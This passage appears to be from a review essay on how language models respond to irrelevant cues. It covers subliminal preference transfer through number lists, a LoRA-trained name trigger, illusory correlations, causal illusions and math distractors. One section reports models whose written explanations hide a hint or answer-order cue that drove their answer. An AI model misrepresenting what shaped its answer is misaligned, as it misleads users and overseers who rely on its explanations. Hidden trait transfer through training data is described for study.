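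Two of their tests support this. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, students picked up almost none of the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to an unprompted model didn't change its stated favourite, and students trained on the number lists didn't pick up the preference either.

Steering vectors probably explain only part of the effect. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. Hadley and Gultepe also found no trace of the vector in students whose teachers had received a prompt, as Blank's teachers had, although they used different models from Blank's.

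### Token entanglement

In *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) proposed that when a model becomes more likely to write "owl", certain number tokens, such as 087, also become more likely. They attributed this to the limited size of the output layer, a constraint known as the softmax bottleneck.

A model computes the logit of each token from its final representation h, a list of numbers:

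logit of token i = wᵢ · h

Here wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers for token i, the same length as h. According to Li and colleagues, a typical model has a vocabulary of between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but h contains only about 4,000 to 8,000 numbers. That is too few for every token to have a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the model can't adjust all the logits independently.

Suppose that the lists for "owl" and 087 both have length 1 and that their product w_owl · w_087 is 0.3. (Most pairs in a real model would overlap much less.) Moving h by 5 units in the direction of "owl" raises the logit of "owl" by 5 and the logit of 087 by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. This multiplies the odds of 087 by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If 087 used to appear 0.1% of the time, it now appears about 0.45% of the time, as long as the logits of the other numbers stay the same.

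The product is the same in either order, so a shift towards 087 should also make "owl" more probable. Hadley and Gultepe report that Zur and colleagues found the effect in both directions, with certain numbers also raising the logits of certain animals. Words in the context tend to become more probable in the output, as Niu and colleagues found with random words. If the same holds for 087, putting it in a prompt would move h towards 087 and therefore also towards "owl".

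Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, questioned whether subliminal learning needs entanglement. They trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and the students still acquired the preference. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a list where teachers with different prompts would write different next tokens. For example, a teacher with an owl prompt might write 4 where a teacher with a lion prompt would write 6. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that leaving these positions out of the training mostly removes the transfer.

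Blank and colleagues also object to the idea that training on the lists only raises the logit of "cat". If it did, the student should also name the cat more often as its least favourite animal, but it never does. The student has apparently learned something about preferences as well as about the word.

These objections weaken entanglement as an explanation of how a preference passes from teacher to student, but the links between numbers and animals may still exist. A divergence token marks where the lists differ, and entanglement could be one of several reasons they differ there. The effect of a stray number in a prompt, where no training takes place, depends on how strong the links are and how many numbers have them. The dispute over subliminal learning doesn't settle either question.

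### A name in the prompt that brings out a preference

Tests of trained students provide some of the clearest evidence that an arbitrary cue can change an answer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on number lists using Qwen's standard system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. In one set-up with a wolf teacher, the students named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

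The name "Qwen" has nothing to do with wolves. Nief and colleagues tested whether it was responsible for the students' preferences. The students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small, removable set of new ones. In students that preferred cats or eagles, most of the preference remained when the researchers switched on the new weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen". The preference almost disappeared when they switched them on everywhere except at that word.

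A user who compared the two system prompts without knowing about the training would see a seemingly meaningless change of wording repeatedly alter the model's favourite animal. The influence is silent, but it has a regular cause. However, the researchers created the link themselves by training on thousands of lists, each preceded by the name, so the result doesn't show how often such links arise by accident in the models people use.

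Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It weakened when they added too few or too many LoRA weights, and it vanished when they trained all the original weights instead. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see transfer that way in a model with 160 million parameters, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary, but their model was much smaller than the others.

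### Information for the model and evidence about the world

Suppose someone asks a model, "A camera at site 087 photographed an animal last night. Was it an owl or a fox?" Suppose the model would give each animal a 50% probability without the site number. If the link between 087 and "owl" adds 1.5 to the owl's logit, as in the example above, the owl's probability rises to e^1.5/(1 + e^1.5), or about 82%.

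If the surveyors numbered their sites at random, owls are no more common at site 087 than anywhere else, so the number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the right answer is still 50%. The extra 32 points come entirely from the model's weights.

The same number can be real evidence about which model wrote a list. If a teacher with an owl prompt writes 087 at 0.45% of positions and an ordinary model writes it at 0.1%, then seeing 087 at one position favours the owl teacher by 4.5 to 1. The models' weights help determine which numbers appear in the list, but they have no effect on what passed the camera in the earlier question.

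So a link in the weights can explain why a number affects an answer without giving any reason to believe the answer. Repeating the question doesn't provide a reason either. A model that samples answers according to its probabilities would output "owl" about 82 times in a hundred, and about as often a week later if its weights hadn't changed. A user who already suspects that 087 is significant could mistake this consistency for confirmation.

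The site number would be evidence of a nearby owl nest if the surveyors had reserved numbers 080 to 089 for such places. A model that had learned this from the survey's records could use the number properly, but a model with an accidental link between the number and owls could give the same answer without knowing anything about the forest.

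## Whether models see relations that the evidence does not support

All four explanations apply only if models find connections that the evidence does not support. This is fairly easy to show with random numbers or a stray word about koalas, because nothing in the input bears on the answer. But much of the evidence people give models has some value, even if it is weak. A model that finds a connection in such evidence may be making a mistake or weighing the evidence sensibly. We can tell which only by working out what the evidence supports.

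### Three tasks for people and models

Mai and colleagues adapted three tasks from psychology and gave them to nine models, which answered each task 100 times. They also recruited 100 people for each task and got usable answers from 99, 99 and 91 of them.

In the community task, the reader sees 39 statements about animals in a fictional forest and chooses which of two groups a teammate should come from. In one statement, for example, a squirrel shares his winter nuts with a turtle, and in another a skunk steals a berry from the market. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group has 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the acts are good in each group. The investment task has the same structure. The reader sees 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements about one company, and 8 favourable and 4 unfavourable about another, then chooses which company's stock to buy.

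The third task consists of two ambiguous stories. One is about a jump in emails before a lost promotion. In the other, the families of the owners of three construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast. The companies later raise their prices drastically, and the reader makes money on shares in one of them. The reader rates how far the events may be connected, from 1 ("not at all") through 4 ("uncertain") to 7 ("a great deal").

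Mai and colleagues' score for illusory pattern perception depends on the perceived strength of a relation. They can't observe this directly, so they estimate it from the answers. In the two choice tasks, the score is 0.5 minus the share of answers that pick the smaller group or company. For the stories, it is the average rating minus 4.

| Task | Answer scored as neutral | People | Average of the models | Range of the models |
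|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community: share choosing the smaller group | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Investment: share choosing the smaller company | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.06 to 0.66 |
| Stories: average rating | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4.14 to 6.46 |

All nine models favoured the larger group in the community task, but the other two tasks had exceptions. In the investment task, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the smaller company 66% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3 8B were so close to an even split that the difference could be chance. A small DeepSeek model rated the stories at 4.14, lower than people did. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time, much closer to an even split than GPT-3.5's 6%, but it rated the stories higher, at 6.24 on average compared with 4.44.

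Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts reduced the gap between models and people but didn't close it. In the community task, the models' average share was 20 percentage points below the human average, compared with 31 under the plain prompt. In the investment task, it was 6 points below, compared with 9. The models' average rating of the stories was 11% higher than the human average, compared with 24%.

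The comparison with people has a weakness in the choice tasks, because a hundred answers from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people answering once. If that person slightly but consistently prefers the larger group, nearly all the answers will go the same way, whereas a hundred people with various slight preferences will split. The share of answers choosing a group therefore reflects how consistent a preference is as well as how strong it is. Mai and colleagues also told models to answer as a child, an elderly person, a college graduate and so on. Each role still chose the smaller group less often than people did, but the same model played every role.

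### Why a careful reasoner would choose the larger group

An even split is the right baseline only if the two groups are equally good choices. Judging only by the acts described, they are. But the teammate may be an animal that the statements don't mention, so the reader has to estimate how the whole group behaves from a sample of its acts.

Suppose the reader starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of good acts between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After k good acts in a sample of N, the expected rate is:

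expected rate = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to the sample, which pulls every estimate towards 50%, most strongly when the sample is small. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, checks the rule with a simulation. A program picks a rate of good acts at random, draws a sample at that rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. The samples with 12 good acts out of 16 came from rates that averaged 72%, while those with 3 out of 4 came from rates that averaged 67%, although the share of good acts is 75% in both.

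For the two groups of animals, the rule gives:

- Larger group: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 19/28 = 0.679
- Smaller group: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 10/15 = 0.667

A reasoner who always picks the group with the higher estimate will choose the larger group every time. Mai and colleagues' score would then be 0.5, the highest possible, even though the reasoner made no mistake. Judged by how often they picked the higher estimate, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did best in the community task, choosing the smaller group 4% and 5% of the time. The same holds in the investment task, where the estimate is 17/26 = 0.654 for the larger group and 9/14 = 0.643 for the smaller.

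However, with the same prior, the probability that the larger group has the higher true rate is only about 52%. That justifies using size to break a tie, but not concluding that the larger group is clearly better.

The counts of 18, 8, 9 and 4 come from a 1976 experiment by the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford, and Costello applies the rule to their results. Participants put the chance of good behaviour at 0.66 for the larger group and 0.56 for the smaller one. The rule predicts a gap in this direction, but only about a tenth as large. Costello suggests that people follow the rule but forget many of the statements at random, and that the smaller remaining samples pull their estimates further towards 50%. This explanation fits language models less well, because the whole list is in their context when they answer.

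Other psychologists doubt that the rule is the right standard. *Normative accounts of illusory correlations* (Bott, Kellen and Klauer, 2021) argues that it has empirical and theoretical limits, and prefers a Bayesian model in which people use overall totals to estimate how often the traits occur together. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) gives the example of someone who usually takes the train and is usually late. She may conclude that the train makes her late, even if she is late just as often when she cycles. It also cites experiments in which people linked the two frequent things although the actual relation was the opposite.

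### What happened when the counts changed

Mai and colleagues ran further versions of the task on four models. The table shows how often each model chose the first group listed, with the estimates from the uniform prior in the second column.

| Good and bad acts in each group | Estimated rates | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 8, against 9 and 4 | 0.679, 0.667 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 68% |
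| 9 and 4, against 9 and 4 | 0.667, 0.667 | 63% | 59% | 48% | 52% |
| 16 and 8, against 9 and 4 | 0.654, 0.667 | 78% | 69% | 72% | 65% |
| 9 and 4, against 7 and 6 | 0.667, 0.533 | 70% | 71% | 80% | 61% |

With equal groups, in the second row, most of the preference disappeared, so the number of statements must have caused much of it. (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still leaned towards the group that used to be larger, perhaps because of its label or its particular statements.)

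In the third row, the smaller group has the higher rate both in the sample and by the rule of succession. All four models still preferred the larger group, as did three of the four in the matching version of the investment task. Mai and colleagues conclude that a larger number of statements can often override a better record.

This choice could come from caution instead of a plain error. The estimate for the smaller group is based on half as much evidence, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, is 0.118, compared with 0.092 for the larger group. A cautious chooser who subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate gets 0.562 for the larger group and 0.549 for the smaller, and so picks the larger. Such caution is common among investors, but it makes less sense when choosing one teammate for one occasion.

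A chooser who isn't cautious could also prefer the larger group if she has a stronger prior. Suppose she adds five imaginary good acts and five bad ones to each sample, instead of one of each. The estimates become 21/34 = 0.618 for the larger group and 14/23 = 0.609 for the smaller one, so she again prefers the larger group. The uniform prior is convenient, but it isn't the only reasonable one for this task.

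Comparing the first and last rows makes the models' choices harder to defend. In the last row, the groups are the same size and their estimated rates differ by 0.133, about eleven times the difference in the first row. A reasoner who picks the better group, with some randomness, should be more consistent when the difference is larger, but all four models were less consistent. GPT-4o chose the group with the higher estimate 95% of the time in the first row but only 70% of the time in the last.

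Caution could explain this only if the chooser subtracted about five standard deviations from each group's estimated rate of good acts, which would lower the estimate to 8% for a group with nine good acts out of thirteen. A stronger prior could explain it only if it were equivalent to adding more than fifty imaginary good acts and more than fifty imaginary bad ones. The models more likely respond to how many good things they have read about a group. Some of their written explanations fit this, giving the larger number of positive statements as the reason for the choice.

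Whether this is an illusion depends on what the models were asked. Mai and colleagues told them to form a "general impression" of each group, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. A large number of good deeds is a reasonable basis for a favorable impression. The choices show that the models give a lot of weight to quantity, but a model could choose the larger group without judging its members to behave better on average. Asking for the share of good acts in each group would test this directly.

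### Whether "uncertain" is the right answer

For the stories, Mai and colleagues treat a rating of 4 as the answer the evidence supports, because the stories suggest a connection but don't establish one. The label "uncertain" fits that situation, but people can be uncertain about an event whether its probability is 20% or 70%, while the other labels on the scale, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", express probabilities.

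With the invented numbers used earlier for the promotion, the probability that the coworker was involved was about 18%, so the right rating is 2 or 3. The other story is more suspicious, since three competitors rarely take their families to the same small hotel by chance and then all raise their prices. Suppose the odds of a secret agreement start at 1 to 9, and the events are 20 times as probable with an agreement as without one. The posterior odds are then 20 to 9, or about 69%, so the right answer is "somewhat likely". On these numbers, the midpoint is too high for the first story and too low for the second, though different starting assumptions would change both probabilities. The people in the study also rated the stories significantly above 4. They too may have inferred more than the evidence supports, or the midpoint may be the wrong standard.

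The control versions allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the midpoint. In one, the order of events counts against a connection, for example when the promotion decision came before the jump in emails. In another, direct evidence supports a connection, such as records showing that the coworker influenced the promotion committee.

| Model | Evidence against | Original stories | Direct evidence |
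|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The models clearly respond to the strength of the evidence. But for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Llama, the ratings of the original stories are about four fifths of the way from the first column to the last, so a suspicious coincidence had most of the effect of documentary proof. Qwen's rating is about halfway, which is easier to defend. Mai and colleagues report these controls only for models, so we don't know where people's ratings would fall.

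GPT-5.2's rating is too high on almost any reading. Its average over the two stories was 6.24, and no rating can exceed 7, so its average for the promotion story must have been at least 5.48. That is between "somewhat likely" and "very likely". If "somewhat likely" means a probability of 60% and the odds start at 1 to 9, the jump in emails would have to be 13.5 times as probable if the coworker was involved as if not. Bosses email people for too many other reasons for that to be plausible. (A reader who distrusted the coworker from the start would need less evidence, but the story gives no reason for distrust.)

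Eight more stories gave similar results. Average ratings over all ten stories ranged from 4.54 for Qwen to 6.17 for GPT-5.2. In nearly all of the new stories, a suspicious contact comes shortly before a decision that hurts the reader. In one, a rival restaurant's manager speaks with the health inspector shortly before the reader's restaurant fails an inspection. Under the first explanation, such a plot would get high ratings, because a writer who mentions the manager's conversation with the inspector usually means it to matter.

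### Looking for the cause inside the models

Mai and colleagues also looked for the internal source of these answers with sparse autoencoders. The numbers in a model's representation of a token mean little when read one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to break such a list of numbers, h, into parts that people may be able to recognise. It rebuilds the list as a weighted sum of fixed directions w₁, w₂ and so on, which researchers call features:

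ĥ = b + Σₖ zₖwₖ

The weight zₖ is the activation of feature k, and b is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes the activations, so the network learns to use only a few features for each token. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the words on which it is most active. Mai and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest categories, such as "negative behaviours", and two human experts assigned the features to them. The experts agreed on 84.2% of the features.

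The team tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the small DeepSeek model) with and without a reminder added to the original prompts. For the choice tasks, the reminder was to label each statement as positive or negative, work out the proportions and ignore the totals. For the stories, it was to consider alternative explanations and weigh the evidence. The reminder brought the community choices 8 to 22 percentage points closer to an even split and lowered the story ratings by 17% to 26%.

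In the community task, features for negative behaviours also became 9% to 17% more active. In the story task, features for analysis became more active and features for plot details became less active. Mai and colleagues infer that the illusions are linked to overall impressions of frequency in the community task and to attention to surface details in the story task.

This inference has several problems. One is that Mai and colleagues add up each feature's activation over all the tokens in the prompt, so the reminder can raise the totals just by making the prompt longer. If a feature has an average activation of 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, its total is 500. Adding 100 tokens with the same average raises the total to 550, even if the model reads the statements the same way. Mai and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages instead of totals, and also tried an unrelated reminder of about the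 same length. The averages led to the same conclusions, and the unrelated reminder had smaller or inconsistent effects, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

Neither check accounts for the wording of the reminder, which contains words such as "harmful" and "careless" in the community task, and "alternative explanations" and "weigh evidence" with the stories. Features for negative behaviour and analysis should respond to those words wherever they appear. A better test would compare the activations only on the statements that both prompts share.

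The ratio of positive to negative activation is also limited evidence of the preference for the larger group, although Mai and colleagues connect the two. The ratio was above 2 in all three models in the community task, but the input contains 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, so a model that simply registered every act would have a similar ratio. The team also used a single autoencoder, made for Llama 3 8B, on both the Llama and the DeepSeek models, and its features may not fit the DeepSeek model as well.

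Mai and colleagues ran an intervention, which gives better evidence than these correlations. They took the ten features that the reminder had changed most. Then they left the reminder out of the prompt and added a small multiple of those changes to the model's internal state while it wrote its answer.

| Model | Smaller group chosen, before | After | Rating of the stories, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
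| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 5.94 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek (8B) | 0.28 | 0.57 | 4.14 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.11 | 0.32 | 5.12 | 4.04 |

The controls on Llama weaken the case for these particular features. Changing ten randomly chosen features, each by the amount the reminder had changed it, raised the share choosing the smaller group to 0.29 and lowered the rating to 5.31. That is two thirds of the effect in the first task and over 40% in the second. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect. The reminder's effect therefore seems to be spread over many features, not just the ten largest. Reversing the direction, which should have strengthened the illusion, left the answers about the same (0.19 and 5.98), and 37 of them were invalid.

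Mai and colleagues say that the method can suppress causal over-inference. But it may just make the model hedge more, which would move its ratings closer to "uncertain" whatever the evidence. Applying the same intervention to the stories with direct evidence would help distinguish these two explanations, because a model that had become better at weighing evidence should still rate those stories near 7.

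### Judging whether a medicine works

Psychologists have a simpler test of over-inference, the contingency judgment task, in which the supported strength is a matter of arithmetic. Participants see a series of patients, learn whether each took a medicine and whether each recovered, and then judge how well the medicine works. The usual measure of the relation is the difference between two conditional probabilities:

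ΔP = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine)

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models 1,000 such series in which ΔP is zero. Each contained 20 to 100 patients. In the 32-patient series that they print, the first half consists of 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered and 3 who did neither. The second half has 3 who recovered without the medicine and 13 who took it and didn't recover. The two halves cancel out:

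| | Recovered | Did not recover | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Did not take it | 3 | 3 | 50% |

So ΔP = 13/26 − 3/6 = 0. (Their own summary of this series gives 13 recoveries out of 16 in both rows, which doesn't match the list, but the difference is zero either way.)

Carro and colleagues tested three models from 2024, collecting ten answers per series. They told each model to act as a doctor or a medical researcher and rate how effective the medicine was, replying only with a number from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), where 50 meant "quite effective".

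| Model | Average rating | Share of answers that were exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.07 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as a causal illusion. This is too strict, because a series with only six untreated patients can't show that a medicine has no effect. With uniform priors for both recovery rates, the expected difference between them given the printed series is zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.19. The scale has no ratings for a harmful medicine, so a careful reasoner might count every possible harmful effect as zero and average over all the possibilities, which gives about 8 on a scale of 100. Uncertainty could therefore justify a rating of 8, but not 33 or 76.

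Knowledge about real drugs can't explain the results, though it could justify higher ratings for one of the study's four categories, established drugs such as paracetamol for fever. The models rated invented medicines such as "Glimber" no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher.

The form of the question probably explains part of the models' ratings. It asks to what extent the medicine works, much as the number-series prompt asked for the regularity. Carro and colleagues also note that models may avoid the ends of a scale. Their study had no human participants for comparison and didn't let the models reason in writing. A yes-or-no question about whether treated patients recovered more often would remove some of these doubts.

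The printed series also suggests a more specific cause. It contains 13 recoveries with the medicine and only 3 without it, and its first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered. A model that counts favourable cases, as the models in the community task seem to have done, would conclude that the medicine works. The uniform prior doesn't justify that conclusion here, because it gives an estimate of one half for both groups (14/28 and 4/8).

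*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports averages of 75.21, 43.46 and 33.75 for the same three models. The 2025 paper gives identical figures for the models' default settings, so the two versions appear to share these results rather than independently confirm them.

The 2024 version has two more tasks. In one, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. GPT-4o mini claimed or hinted at a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases by human writers, but those described ordinary research, and some of the models' headlines may be jokes.

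The other task concerned superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt included two people's accounts. In one, the bad luck came before the broken mirror, and in the other it had a more ordinary cause. The models rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The average ratings were 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Carro and colleagues again treat zero as the correct answer, but here the models were asked for P(outcome | cause) rather than ΔP. Some people who break a mirror will have bad luck anyway, so a model that infers no causal connection could still give a rating above zero.

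## Whether unrelated details change the answers, and whether longer reasoning helps

A man who likes yellow may well drive a school bus, so the changed answer in that example isn't necessarily wrong. Questions with known answers show whether an unrelated cue can also make a model answer incorrectly.

In an early test, described in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples, and had them reason step by step. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. Their explanations argued for (A) from the content of the question and never mentioned the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a related result from this early work, in which text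 that suggested an answer shifted the models' choices, but their reasoning did not mention it.

The pattern in the letters was real. If the right answers were placed at random among four options, all five examples would have (A) as the answer in only one of 4⁵ = 1,024 prompts. Someone who noticed this could reasonably guess that the next answer is (A) too. But an answer's position is not evidence about the question's subject, and the explanations presented (A) as a conclusion about that subject.

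### Why the written reasoning can leave out the cue

The letters in the examples stay in the context while the model reasons, and they can affect the answer in two ways. They can directly make the final "(A)" more probable, regardless of the reasoning. They can also make arguments for (A) more probable from the first line, so that the answer follows from the reasoning but the reasoning itself is biased. Ordinary text doesn't teach a model to mention the letters in either case, because people who explain an exam answer write about the subject, not the answer's position.

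Many reasoning models write their thinking separately from the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 such models with public weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of the cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore see no acknowledgment of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

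These rates may overstate how often models would mention the kind of cue discussed here. A hint is easy to mention because it suggests a particular answer. A model has no obvious reason to mention a stray word such as "yellow", which doesn't openly suggest any answer, even if the word's meaning influences its response.

Asking a model to explain its answer usually doesn't reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' thinking, such as a note to avoid Lincoln. The insertions changed the answers, but the models seldom mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. When the inserted reason was extreme, Qwen3-235B disclosed it 17.9% of the time, and the rates for most models were close to zero.

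*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a hint makes a model try option (B) first, and the model then finds a valid proof of (B). The proof is a genuine reason for the answer, and the hint only affected which option the model tried first. The objection is fair when the reasoning would have exposed a bad hint. But it doesn't defend the explanations in the always-(A) experiment, where models argued for wrong answers they would often have avoided if the examples had been in another order.

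### An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

When models solve school math problems, their reasoning often shows the influence of an irrelevant detail. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added sentences to such problems that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

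| Model | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Of the two models that reason at length before answering, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, but o1-mini lost nearly as many as GPT-4o.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solution steps from their training data and don't reason formally. The models may instead be treating every number in a school problem as relevant, which would fit the first explanation. Some of the added sentences encourage this. In one problem, the solver must work out what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year", and o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. A careful pupil would ignore the remark, but "assuming" normally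 introduces information the solver needs. The problem about small kiwis is a fairer test, because a small kiwi clearly still counts.

Other researchers have criticised the study's statistics. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on the main set of problems, in which only names and numbers change, and found a significant effect for only 8 of them. It also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, which explains part of the decline in some models. This criticism doesn't concern the problems with an extra sentence, where GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is much too large to be sampling error.

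A problem might be harder simply because it is longer and has more numbers, whether or not the added details are relevant. Qu and Gomes (2026) tested this with neutral sentences in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original problems with irrelevant sentences were not public, so they built a new set and two control sets of about the same length. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

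| Added sentence | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 95.0% |
| Neutral, without numbers | 23.7% | 94.1% |
| Neutral, with the distractor's numbers | 17.4% | 89.8% |
| Distractor | 14.0% | 78.0% |

Extra words alone made almost no difference. With reasoning, a number in a purely descriptive sentence lowered the model's score by about 5 points, and the same number in a sentence that seemed to call for a calculation lowered it by 17. So the number alone explains some of the loss, but most of it depends on whether the sentence seems to call for a calculation. That favours the first explanation. Word associations could still contribute, because "smaller" often goes with subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn "discount" into a multiplication whatever the context.

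Whether reasoning protects a model depends on how the loss is measured. In the table, the distractor lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it answered directly and by 17 when it reasoned. But when answering directly, Llama solved only 24% of the problems even without the distractor, so it had few right answers to lose. The proportion of right answers lost is therefore the better guide here, and it was 42% without reasoning and 18% with it. By that measure, reasoning helped a good deal but didn't remove the effect.

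Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the model the error arises. They took problems that Llama solved with the neutral sentence but not with the distractor. One layer at a time, they replaced the model's internal representation of the distractor problem with that of the neutral one, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. The replacement had its full effect up to layer 22 of 80, but only a tenth of that effect by layer 36, so by then the model had already extracted the wrong plan from the text. On ordinary problems, the model selects which operations to perform in these same layers, and the specific numbers enter the calculation only around layer 40. The distractor therefore seems to affect whether the model subtracts, not what it subtracts.

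They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads that made the model less likely to use the distractor when they attended to it. The model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong. When they doubled the output of a similar number of heads from other layers, it solved 19%, so part of the recovery comes from disturbing the model at all. Still, the difference is good evidence that the 134 heads matter.

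Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and stronger models may do better, but the recent evidence is mixed. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models that cannot reason at length. In *DAGGER* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, reasoning models did hold up better. Distractors lowered their scores by 14.2 to 19.9 points, compared with up to 40.7 for ordinary models, though the reasoning models wrote about five times as many tokens. Both studies compare models that differ in much besides reasoning, so neither can isolate its effect.

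Some newer models are barely affected by unnecessary text when it is in a solution rather than in the problem. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on chains of thought with extra or missing steps. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash changed by at most one point. Ignoring an unnecessary step is probably easier than ignoring an unnecessary fact, because the model can still tell from the problem what to calculate.

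### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. The simplest task starts with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In between, they put one to five distractors, either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

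They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways:

- In the controlled setting, they told the model how much to think, with words from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in levels low, medium and high.
- In the natural setting, they didn't mention length. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy at each rank.

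With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both the controlled and natural settings. With Python code distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled setting. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five numerical distractors fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setting, but it did not collapse in the controlled setting. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy with Python code distractors improved in the controlled setting when it was allowed to reason longer. It may have been more stable partly because it wrote less than the other two models on the numerical questions.

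The reasoning texts show how the errors develop. A model discusses the distractors, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the distractors. It also tries to use every piece of information in the prompt, as the first explanation predicts.

o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve that instead. In the controlled setting, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, apparently because they hid the resemblance.

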